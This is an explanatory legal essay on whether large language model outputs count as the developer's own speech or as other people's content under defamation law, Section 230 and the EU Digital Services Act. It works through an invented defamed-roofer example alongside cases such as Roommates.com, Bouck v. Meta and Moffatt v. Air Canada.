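# Whether AI model outputs are the developer's own speech or other people's content

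## How a model produces an answer, and why the law asks who is speaking

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one small piece of text at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to ask about other people, such as a surgeon, a school board candidate or a builder who has quoted for a job. Some of the answers are false, and a few of those cause someone to lose their reputation or livelihood.

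Most legal systems let a person injured by a statement sue whoever made it. That party is usually easy to identify for a newspaper article, but several parties contribute to the wording of a model's output (the text it produces in reply to a prompt). Strangers wrote the pages the model learned from, a company (the developer) trained it, sometimes another company (the deployer) offers it to the public, and a user typed the prompt. A court might treat the output as the developer's own speech, as other people's content, as something the user and the developer made together, or as a product that is nobody's speech. That choice determines whom the injured person can sue, if anyone.

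### From the training corpus to the next word

The developer first gathers a training corpus, a large body of text, much of it from the internet. A training program runs the model over the corpus and has it predict each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. After each batch of predictions, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to encode grammar, many facts, and the typical form of texts such as bad reviews of roofers. They do not contain a file on each person that an employee could open and correct.

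At this stage the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. So the developer trains it further, in a step called post-training, on examples of good answers and on ratings that people or other models give its answers. Through this training, the developer shapes how readily the model declines a question, how it expresses doubt, and whether it will link a private person to a crime. The developer or deployer then writes standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, which come before the user's prompt in every conversation and which the user normally never sees.

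All of that text goes into the model together, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If c stands for everything in the input and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the answer, the chance of getting exactly that answer is

P(t₁, …, tₙ | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

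Suppose the answer so far ends with "the owner lost his contractor's", and the model gives "licence" a probability of 0.9. The software will then nearly always write "licence", whether or not the owner lost it. None of the probabilities multiplied together to score an answer measures whether the answer is true. True continuations tend to score well because training and post-training favoured them, but this helps much more with widely documented facts, such as the capital of France, than with facts about a roofer who appears on four web pages.

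The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that a small change in the wording of a prompt can change the output, and that the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. Both matter in court because a person harmed by an answer may be unable to reproduce it, and ordinarily nobody at the developer read it before the user did. Newer systems often go through long intermediate reasoning or search the web before they answer, but the same loop still produces the answer.

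Three terms recur in the disputes. Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce passages of its training text word for word, or nearly word for word. A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact and that its sources do not support. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes an answer.

### An invented roofer

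Orrin Tasker does not exist, and neither does his firm, Tasker Roofing. A homeowner asks a chatbot whether the firm is any good and gets this:

> Tasker Roofing leaves houses open to the rain for weeks and then stops answering the phone. Its owner, Orrin Tasker, lost his contractor's licence in 2019. He has also defrauded elderly customers by billing them for repairs he never made.

This example assumes that all of the output is false. The complaint about the rain is a copied sentence, which a customer wrote in those words on a review site. The licence claim is a merged sentence. One web page correctly names Tasker as the owner of the firm, and another correctly records that a different Orrin Tasker, in a different state, lost a licence in 2019. The fraud claim is an invented sentence that appears on no web page.

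Real complaints look much like this. The Congressional Research Service described a suit over a merged sentence, in which a summary in Microsoft's Bing search engine allegedly confused the plaintiff with a man of similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, complains of invented sentences. According to the Delaware ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), he alleges that Google's AI products accused him of sexual assault, said he had a criminal record, and made up the sources.

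### What Tasker would have to prove

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement to somebody else that damages a person's reputation. Adams listed five elements under Delaware law: the statement is defamatory in character, the defendant published it to a third party, it refers to the plaintiff, the third party understood its defamatory character, and it caused injury. "Published" here only means communicated to a third party, so one homeowner reading one answer is enough. If Tasker alone had typed the question and read the answer, there would be no publication.

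A plaintiff must also show fault, and how much depends on who the plaintiff is. Most states require private figures, which a little-known roofer probably is, to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of ordinary care. In Tennessee, whose law Google wanted the court to apply, it can be enough that the defendant was negligent in failing to find out whether the statement was true. Public figures must prove actual malice, a rule that goes back to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Actual malice means knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, and has nothing to do with spite.

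Both standards fit a human writer better than a model that generates text by sampling. A plaintiff will usually have to look for fault in the people at the company, including what they knew about how often the model made things up and whether they ignored a letter of complaint. That difficulty remains even if everyone agrees that the developer is the speaker. Google accepted only for the purposes of its motion that an AI output "can be defamatory", and Adams took no position on the point, so that premise is not entirely settled either.

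Courts have long sorted defendants by their role in spreading a statement. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024) describes two of the older classes. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is as liable for repeating a libel as if it had written it. A distributor, such as a library or a newsstand, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory statement. A third class is the conduit. The standard example is a telephone company, which carries calls without taking part in them and is ordinarily not liable for what callers say.

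Early online services did not fit these classes well. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe like a newsstand because it had no editorial control over the publication at issue. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because its software and volunteer "Board Leaders" deleted offensive posts. Prodigy was receiving more than 60,000 messages a day and could not read them all. The ruling gave online services a reason to stop deleting posts, and Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to remove that incentive.

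### Section 230 and the words "in part"

Section 230 protects intermediaries, which are services that carry, host or find other people's content. Under Section 230(c)(1), courts may not treat the provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Section 230(f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. According to Brannon and Holmes, the provision protects a defendant only if the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from another information content provider.

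For a chatbot, the dispute is mostly over the last of these, and the words "in whole or in part" make it hard for developers to win. A developer loses protection if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the sentence about fraud. But almost any website "develops" its content in some loose sense, by sorting it or laying it out, so a literal reading would leave the statute protecting almost no one.

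The leading attempt to find a limit came from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California. Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted them. To register, subscribers had to disclose their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and state their preferences on the same points, mostly by picking from menus. Two fair housing councils sued the site for discrimination. Kozinski (2008), in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, wrote for the majority that "development" means "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", which lawyers now call the material contribution test.

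The majority applied it feature by feature. The site had no immunity for its compulsory questions, for the profile pages it built from the answers, or for a search and e-mail system that filtered listings by those answers. It kept its immunity for what subscribers wrote in a blank "Additional Comments" box, some of it openly discriminatory, because the site neither asked for such remarks nor shaped them. A company can therefore be both an intermediary and a content provider for different parts of the same page.

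Kozinski also gave an example from libel. An editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message or trims it for length stays immune. But one who removes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person "did not steal the artwork" makes an innocent message libelous and loses the immunity, though the person named would still have to prove the libel. The site had argued that the subscriber was the real publisher because the subscriber took the last step before publication. Kozinski rejected this, reasoning that a projectionist doesn't become a film's maker by pushing the last button before it appears.

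Three judges dissented. McKeown objected that the majority had let its view of housing discrimination decide a question about immunity, and that sorting and searching other people's information was exactly what Congress had meant to protect. McKeown also complained that the new test gave services no clear rule. That complaint has some force, and the majority partly conceded it by directing that close cases be resolved in favour of immunity.

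Tasker's three sentences get different results under this test. The merged sentence resembles the missing "not" because it combines two harmless statements into a damaging one. But a later case, *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, helps the developer. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, an entry in Google's search results wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. A federal appeals court held Google immune because its automated edits, such as removing spaces, had not materially contributed to the defamatory meaning. How much a system can rewrite before *O'Kroley* no longer applies is an open question.

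The copied sentence seems safest for the developer, but immunity may depend on how the developer got it. In *Roommates.com*, the majority endorsed an earlier holding that an editor is immune for passing on material that its author tendered for posting online, but not for material that the editor took and published. Tasker's customer gave the review to a review site, and nobody gave it to the chatbot. For the invented sentence, the developer has to find some "other" provider in the user's prompt or in the corpus as a whole. It will probably argue that a model is a neutral tool that handles lawful and unlawful requests the same way.

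The statute's practical value has also shrunk. The *Roommates.com* majority wanted it to protect websites from the cost of long lawsuits as well as from liability. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, a panel of the same court held that a company cannot immediately appeal a decision denying it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warned that services would have to pay to defend suits that the statute ultimately bars. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Section 230* coverage, described the change as one from immunity against lawsuits to a mere defence against liability. Both oppose the ruling, but they seem right about its procedural effect. A developer that loses the Section 230 argument early may now have to keep litigating the case before a higher court reviews that decision.

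In early August, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described the application of Section 230 to generated text as an issue of first impression. The following month, a federal judge in Illinois let part of a defamation suit over Google's generated search summaries go forward, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Congress could also make much of the argument moot by passing a bill, announced in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2025), that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment.

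Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, a service that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it if the service has no actual knowledge of illegal content. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it must act quickly to remove or block the content to avoid liability. According to *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, whether a service can rely on this hosting privilege depends on whether it played a "neutral" or an "active" role.

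### Whom Tasker can sue

Each way of classifying the output already has some support. A Munich court has held Google directly liable for an AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, because it considered the summary Google's own content, as Glyn Moody reported in Techdirt's *Liability* coverage. The argument that the output is other people's content relies on the search-engine cases. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes the law professor Eric Goldman on a possible future in which courts treat the model and the prompting user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects claims about a system's design to survive the early stages of a lawsuit more often than claims about publishing third-party content.

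| If the output is | Tasker can sue | When |
|---|---|---|
| the developer's own speech | the developer, over all three sentences | he proves the elements of defamation and fault: negligence in most states if he is a private figure, actual malice if he is a public one |
| other people's content | the reviewer, over the copied sentence; over the invented one, perhaps nobody | in the US, Section 230 protects the developer even after a complaint; in the EU, the developer loses the hosting privilege if it knew and failed to act |
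| the joint work of user and developer | the developer, and possibly a user who steered the answer | the party he sues helped to make the sentence unlawful and was at fault |
| a product and nobody's speech | the developer, as a manufacturer | he shows a defective design and a kind of harm that product law covers |

In every row, the reviewer who wrote the copied sentence is answerable for the original review, and a homeowner who reads the answer and repeats it around town as fact is answerable for repeating it. The choice of row matters most for the invented sentence, which is the most serious of the three accusations. If the output is other people's content, Tasker has no author to pursue for that sentence.

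The American entry in that row may look surprising, because a complaint normally changes a distributor's position. The rule comes from *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An unknown user posted an advertisement for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. The company removed it after Zeran complained, but a similar one replaced it. The appeals court rejected Zeran's argument that Section 230 abolished only publisher liability and left intact a distributor's duty to act once notified. Other appeals courts largely followed, though Brannon and Holmes see signs of a retreat in more recent cases.

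### Two questions inside one word

The law firm Morrison Foerster asks, "When an AI model generates an output, whose speech is it?" The firm means the Section 230 question of whether the information came from somebody else. But the word "speech" also suggests the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to punish expression. The First Amendment question is whether the Constitution protects the statement. People often switch between the two questions.

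Whether a company is the speaker and whether the First Amendment protects it are separate questions. A newspaper is the speaker of its own front page and is liable for libels there, but it is also among the parties the First Amendment protects most strongly, in part through the actual malice rule. A developer could likewise lose every argument about attribution and still insist that a politician prove actual malice. If Congress repealed Section 230, the Constitution might still block some claims over other people's content, though Brannon and Holmes think it would probably block fewer than the statute does now. In *Roommates.com*, the majority decided who had developed the content and left it to the trial court to consider whether the First Amendment protected the site's questions.

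In a single case, an answer that helps a company on one of these questions can hurt it on the other. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court discussed a platform's sorting of its users' posts as a kind of editorial judgment. Weeks later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if such choices are the platform's own expression, TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child was TikTok's own speech. Crowell & Moring lists the result among the setbacks for Section 230. If a developer defends its model's answers as its own protected expression, Tasker's lawyer can likewise argue that they are the developer's own speech.

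## The case that the developer is the speaker

Tasker's lawyer would probably start with the sentence accusing Tasker of fraud. To claim Section 230 protection for it, the developer would have to identify someone else who provided it, but neither the homeowner's question nor any page in the training corpus makes that accusation. The remaining candidate is the developer, which built and runs the model.

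People who think the developer is the speaker argue mainly that there is no one else it could be. They add that the developer alone chooses the data, the training objective, the post-training and the standing instructions, and that the answer reaches the reader in one voice under a company's name. These additional points are almost unnecessary for the fraud sentence, but they matter more for the other two sentences, which have outside sources.

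### An accusation with no other author

The best-known defender of the view is Eugene Volokh, a specialist in free-speech law. In March 2023, he asked ChatGPT about some people in the news. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, it answered that a public figure, whom Volokh calls only R.R., had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and it supplied an invented Reuters quotation as evidence. Other prompts produced false claims that several law professors had been accused of sexual harassment. That August, Volokh's *Large Libel Models* (2023) examined when the companies behind such programs should be liable.

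*Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, part of a draft Volokh serialised on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, starts from *Zeran*. The appeals court in that case said Congress had chosen not to impose liability on companies that serve as intermediaries for other people's messages. Volokh replies that Congress made no such choice for companies that create messages no third party expressed. He argues that if a program produces a damaging accusation from text that doesn't contain it, the program's maker has materially contributed to whatever is unlawful about the accusation.

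A developer can answer that the model learned all its words, and how to combine them, from other people. Volokh accepts that the output is to some degree derivative, but so is everyone's writing. Under existing decisions, a blogger who reposts somebody else's online text is immune, but one who writes a new accusation is not, even if each word came from a different web page. The comparison is a good one because it applies whenever the output contains an accusation found in none of the sources, whatever happens inside the model.

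Volokh also points out that in ordinary Section 230 cases the injured person can still sue somebody, at least in theory. If developers were immune for what their models invent, that person would have no one to sue. Baughman (2026), a practising lawyer, makes the same point in *Defamation by chatbot* and calls the result an accountability vacuum new to defamation law. This policy argument is weaker than the argument from the text. Victims of anonymous posters often have no practical remedy either, and courts have accepted that since *Zeran*. But an anonymous poster is liable if found, and no such person exists for the sentence about Tasker and fraud, which makes it harder to believe that Congress meant to protect the developer there.

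### Whose choices, and whose voice

A developer strongly influences what its model will and won't say about people. Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, notes that the tuning can continue after release, through filters and classifiers that moderate the output. The customer who wrote the roofing review and the homeowner who typed the question have no comparable control. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) describes the choice of data, tuning and guardrails as "expressive speech decisions".

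The law professor Jess Miers argued for immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), but has since changed sides for roughly this reason. By early 2026, Miers was telling Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems reflecting the intentions of their developers". That would make the developer at least a partial creator of the output, which is enough to lose Section 230's protection.

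"Intentions" seems too strong a word for a hallucination. A developer can control how often its model links private people to crimes, but no one at the company decided to accuse Orrin Tasker of cheating the elderly. That control is enough for the view that the developer is the speaker, because the statute's definition depends on responsibility for creating the information and doesn't mention intent. It also puts the developer in the best position to make similar statements less likely.

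The point about voice concerns what readers believe. In Volokh's example, Alan defames Betty on his WordPress blog, and readers will recognise the post as Alan's speech whether they find it through Google or on WordPress. A chatbot's answer instead carries the program's credibility, and Baughman expects readers to trust a fabricated accusation more when it appears under the name of Google, OpenAI or Meta. The homeowner who reads three sentences about Tasker cannot tell that they have three different origins.

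Companies try to distance themselves from their chatbots' answers with disclaimers. Google's Bard, an earlier version of Gemini, used to display a notice that its answers might be inaccurate and didn't represent Google's views. Volokh argues in another excerpt from his draft *Large Libel Models*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that such notices can't work as waivers. A user might agree to give up a claim against the company, but Tasker, who is not the user, hasn't agreed to anything.

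### The statute's authors and Justice Gorsuch

Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox wrote Section 230 as members of the House of Representatives. Wyden and Cox (2023) wrote that the law plainly does not protect anyone who creates or develops content, even in part, and that programs such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". Cox told The Washington Post the same year that Section 230 would be no defence against a claim that ChatGPT's content is illegal, according to Reason.

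Courts interpret the words that Congress enacted, so two sponsors' opinions from 27 years later are useful to know but carry little formal weight. The "by definition" argument is also weaker than it seems, because calling a technology generative doesn't settle whether a particular sentence was new. For example, a model that repeats a customer's review word for word has created nothing in the relevant sense.

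Not everyone in Congress treated the matter as settled, either. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for content their systems generate, but another senator's objection blocked it. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that Hawley was anticipating that courts would keep extending Section 230 as far as they could. Walke said some courts had already treated a "content neutral" algorithm as enough to protect a company.

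Justice Neil Gorsuch took up that idea of neutrality in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that Section 230 did not cover YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. According to the Court's transcript, Gorsuch began with the statute's list of what access software providers do, which includes "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". He took those activities to be protected, so a company would have to do something beyond them to become a content provider.

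Gorsuch then gave an example of something beyond them, the poetry and polemics that artificial intelligence already generated. He said this content "is not protected". He suggested that the Ninth Circuit's test, which protects companies that offer "neutral tools", might be mistaken, because a tool can follow neutral rules and still produce content of its own. The family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, said this wasn't the family's theory, but he preferred it to Google's.

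This exchange carries limited weight. Gorsuch offered the remark about AI as a premise for a question about YouTube, following it with "let's assume that's right," and the Court then resolved the case without interpreting Section 230. The criticism of neutrality as a test still applies. A developer can run the same program on every prompt, with no preference for libel over truth, and some of the output will still be statements that nobody else made.

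Gorsuch's premise also helps developers in one respect. Digesting a text means summarising it, so a faithful summary of somebody's web page might be protected even though the model chose every word. Volokh, following the law professor Derek Bambauer, similarly concedes in a footnote that a program may remain immune if it accurately restates or summarises its sources.

### Who wrote the scam advertisements?

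American judges have since tested the distinction between carrying content and creating it in suits over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The main rulings came at the pleading stage, where a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. These rulings therefore show what would make Meta lose its immunity, but they don't establish what its software actually did.

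Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over advertisements that showed him promoting fake cryptocurrency investments. Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the suit in June 2024, Stempel reported for Reuters in *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest's US lawsuit*. Forrest had alleged that Meta's tools ultimately decide what a finished advertisement looks like and automatically adjust it towards versions that people are more likely to click. Pitts found that this raised a factual dispute about Meta's part in making the advertisements. Forrest said it was the first time a social media company had failed to use Section 230 as a defence in an American civil case over its advertising business, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Must Face Australian Billionaire Forrest's U.S. Lawsuit* (2024).

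*Bouck v. Meta* comes closer to a chatbot's answer. The plaintiffs had bought shares in a Chinese penny stock after scammers drew them into WhatsApp groups through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and the shares became nearly worthless. On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California denied Meta immunity. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion, which goes through three of Meta's tools:

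- Flexible Format selects the images, layout and placement that Meta predicts will perform best.
- Dynamic Creative takes pictures, text and other pieces and recombines them for each viewer.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to alter images and write new versions of the text.

The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers used these tools to produce at least 86 variations of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known market strategist at Bank of America. Seeborg also relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who told Advantage+ Creative to make an advertisement asking whether people were interested in earning 10% a week. The tool returned that line and others the journalist had not supplied, including one that offered people living "paycheck to paycheck" a steady weekly income from a proven system.

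Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided all the offending content. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) quotes Seeborg's answer that the statute lets a service "structure the information provided by users" but does not let it "create the information itself". Seeborg accepted that the tool would never have written the language without the scammers' inspiration, but said it was "still the creation of Meta".

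Seeborg decided a companion case the same day and reached the opposite result. John Suddeth, a Florida investment professional, and others in the trade sued Meta because scammers had used their names and faces to promote another Chinese stock. They alleged that the scammers had made and uploaded the advertisements and that Meta had amplified them with its targeting systems. Seeborg held that amplification only facilitated other people's fraud (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend*, 2026). Section 230 barred most of the claims, and the rest failed for other reasons.

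The two rulings are about as close to a controlled comparison as litigation gets. The judge, the defendant and the type of scam were the same, and the outcome on immunity depended on whether the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's software had written part of the text. But that was a difference in the complaints, and not necessarily in the facts. The scammers who impersonated Suddeth may also have used Advantage+ Creative without the plaintiffs' lawyers knowing or mentioning it.

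The use of AI is not decisive by itself. Crowell & Moring points to *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same federal court found that a website kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate content. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 covers text a model repeats verbatim but not text it newly creates.

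If that reading is right, Tasker has a better case than the *Bouck* plaintiffs had. The scammers asked Meta's tool for a fraudulent advertisement and got a more persuasive one. In Tasker's case, the software produced an accusation of fraud in answer to a homeowner's innocent question, so it contributed more to the wrongdoing. But the precedent is weak, because a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers writing for the firm Katten, say its practical importance depends on whether other courts follow it.

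### What has happened since June

The *Bouck* plaintiffs soon lost on other grounds. On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed their suit under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 federal statute that bars many state-law class actions over false statements connected with the purchase of securities. As Goldman's blog explains, the theory that had defeated Meta's immunity also led to the dismissal, because if Meta helped write the false statements, the plaintiffs were suing over Meta's own misstatements about a stock. On July 17, another judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, for the same reason.

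None of this undermines Seeborg's reasoning about Section 230, and the securities statute has no bearing on a roofer's libel claim. But this makes *Bouck* unlikely to produce evidence about how much the tools actually wrote.

*Forrest* may not produce much either. On August 10, 2026, Pitts found that Meta had destroyed essential data or allowed its erasure, according to B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026). Cyber Daily reports that, as a sanction, the jury must treat every missing record as a case in which Meta's tools helped create the scam advertisement. That instruction gives Forrest a large advantage, but a verdict based on it would reflect what the jury had to assume about those advertisements and would be little evidence of what the software had done.

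Libel claims over chatbot answers are also moving forward. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that Google failed in July to have Starbuck's suit dismissed.

### "Nobody here wrote that"

The most natural objection to this view is that no employee thought of the sentence about Tasker, read it, or had reason to suspect it was there. Truth on the Market's *How Will the Law Deal with AI Getting Facts Wrong?* (2023) warns that plaintiffs, especially public figures, may find it hard to prove that an AI had the state of mind that defamation requires. It also concludes that Section 230 probably does not cover text a language model develops. These two points are compatible because a company can lose on authorship and still win on fault, as OpenAI in effect did in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025).

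Volokh relies on notice to establish fault. If the people who run the company are told that their model keeps making a particular false accusation and they do nothing, they know what they are publishing. A private figure like Tasker could instead point to careless design or testing. Volokh admits that this could be burdensome, since lay judges and juries might have to decide which designs were technically feasible, as they already do for cars and medicines. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), Volokh also thinks the First Amendment probably covers AI output, with the usual exception for defamation.

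Seeborg was less patient with the objection in *Bouck*, where Meta argued that it had not known what the advertisements contained because it relied heavily on automated review. Seeborg replied that Meta could not plead ignorance after choosing to use software for the first check. He also suggested that Meta may have acquired knowledge when a scammer typed the request into the tool. Goldman's blog calls this treatment superficial, which seems fair because Seeborg did not develop either theory his reasoning could rest on, namely that a program's processing of a text counts as its owner's knowledge or that delegating review to a program counts as wilful blindness.

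The reasoning also applies poorly to libel. Seeborg thought the advertisements were so obviously absurd that even a quick look would arouse suspicion. But the statement that a roofer lost his licence in 2019 looks ordinary, and a reader or a screening program would have to check a public register to find out that it was false.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for words that no employee chose. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a traveller could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The answer linked to another page on the site that contradicted it, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal member,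 Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and he awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

The Air Canada case is often cited for more than it supports. It was a small claim about negligent misrepresentation, brought by a customer who had relied on the chatbot's answer, and such decisions do not bind courts. Rivers did not examine how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a large language model. He held Air Canada responsible for the answer as the company that offered the chatbot to the public, which makes it the deployer in the terms used here, whatever its part in building the system. Where the deployer and developer are different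 companies, the argument about voice identifies the deployer as the speaker, because its name is on the page, while the argument about training identifies the developer. The words "in part" would let an American court treat both as content providers.

Rivers's answer does rule out the possibility, raised in Reason, that a chatbot might itself count as an information content provider, with its developer as an intermediary for its speech. The definition covers "any person or entity", and a program that can't own property or be sued is unlikely to be either. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about the federal hacking statute in the summer of 2026. As Mike Masnick describes the ruling in Techdirt's *negligence* coverage, a person does the "accessing" when an AI agent enters a computer system, and the hard part is working out which person.

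Developers can also object that they cannot foresee what a model will say. Reason observes that Google's parent company trained Gemini and set limits for it but can't predict its every response. That is true of individual sentences but much less true of the general pattern, because developers know that their models sometimes invent facts about people, and they warn users about it. A disclaimer that fails as a waiver may even help the plaintiff, as evidence that the company expected such errors. Foreseeability could still matter to fault, for instance if a developer had taken every precaution reasonable at the time, but it has little to do with whether somebody else created the sentence.

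### The three sentences about Tasker

The view is strongest for the invented sentence about fraud. Baughman thinks that a developer's claim to have merely "remixed" its training data should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information existed nowhere before. Tasker could hardly prove that alone, since he can't search the training corpus. But Section 230 is an affirmative defence, so the company has to show that it applies, as Seeborg noted in the *Suddeth* order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The developer has the corpus and can look for a page that accuses Tasker of fraud, which would show that the sentence was not invented. Without such a page, it has no other provider to name.

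The developer can name two providers for the merged sentence about the licence, but both told the truth. The model alone created the falsehood by joining their statements. Volokh's blogger, who assembles other people's words into a new accusation, is in the same position. Techdirt reported that the Munich court took a comparable view when Google's summary mixed up publishers with disreputable companies. The developer would cite *O'Kroley* and describe the sentence as a clumsy digest of two pages, but in that case Google had displayed existing text with small automated edits. Here the model composed a sentence that attributes one man's disgrace to another, so the developer should probably lose under the material contribution test.

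The view that the developer is the speaker fails for the copied complaint about the rain, and Volokh more or less says so. A person who reposts text from the internet is immune, and Volokh treats text as intended for the internet if somebody has already posted it there. That is more generous to developers than the distinction in *Roommates.com* between material that an author tendered and material that an editor took. Tasker could still argue that the chatbot presented one angry customer's complaint from a review site as its own finding about the firm. Crowell & Moring warns that a summary of user reviews may count as new content. But this sentence is not a summary, and it was just as damaging and false when the customer posted it, so Tasker would do better to sue the customer over it.

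## The case that the output is other people's content

The developer did not write the complaint about the rain, so it has a good argument that it should not be held responsible for that sentence. People who regard a model's output as other people's content want courts to treat much more of the answer the same way.

Proponents argue that whatever a model can say about Orrin Tasker comes from text that other people wrote, either in the training corpus or on a page the system has just fetched. In their view, the developer adds nothing about him, because its employees have never heard of him and built a general procedure that combines text the same way for every name. Courts, they say, have long protected automated tools that select, shorten and rearrange other people's text. If a search engine can do that without becoming the author of its results, they argue, a chatbot should be able to as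 well.

The statute's wording gives this view some support. The U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) covers "access software providers", which it defines to include makers of software that can "organize, reorganize, or translate content" or do the picking and digesting that Gorsuch discussed. A model arguably does all of these things. But the definition only helps determine which companies can invoke the statute. A company that qualifies must still show that the information came from someone else, which Roommates.com could not do for its compulsory questions.

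Jess Miers argued in Techdirt in March 2023 that ChatGPT's output was other people's content, but later took the opposite view. When the article appeared, Miers worked for Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition whose partners included Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, according to Hendrix (2023) in *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability*. The article was a reply to Perault (2023), who argued in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* that ChatGPT at least co-created its output. Miers answered that the output was "entirely composed of third-party information scraped from the web", which made ChatGPT much like a search engine or the autocomplete feature that predicts the rest of a query.

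Autocomplete is the more useful comparison, because a suggested search term need not appear on any web page. Miers cites *Obado v. Magedson*, in which a man complained that search engines linked his name with the word "criminal". The court protected the suggestions, reasoning that they showed only that other websites and users had made the connection. German courts have been less protective of autocomplete, and courts in Munich and Berlin have classified Google's AI Overview differently. Still, a suggested search term makes no claim, unlike a sentence such as "he has also defrauded elderly customers".

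"Entirely composed of third-party information" could mean that the words came from elsewhere, or that the facts did. Only the second meaning would help the developer much. A commenter on the article asked what would happen if a model applied a pattern from one context to material from another and reached a conclusion nobody had published. Miers conceded that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and relied more on the user's role in supplying the query. The commenter's example is much more common now than in 2023, since newer models often reason at length before they answer.

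### Which answers have a source

Law professor Derek Bambauer and computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu defended a more limited version in *Authorbots* (2023). They describe ChatGPT as roughly "an auto-completion tool on steroids" that produces a pastiche of its training text. They think Section 230 protects more of the output than most commentators believe, though how much depends on how the answer relates to the training text.

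If the answer reproduces a claim from the corpus exactly or almost exactly, they expect courts to treat the model as having retrieved it. They expect the same result if the answer rewords the claim, because courts regard summarising as a publisher's ordinary work and the model has added no new meaning. The developer probably loses if the claim has no basis in the corpus, which can happen because the model combined unrelated information or made the claim up. They find no cases similar to one in which a leading question draws an accusation out of the model.

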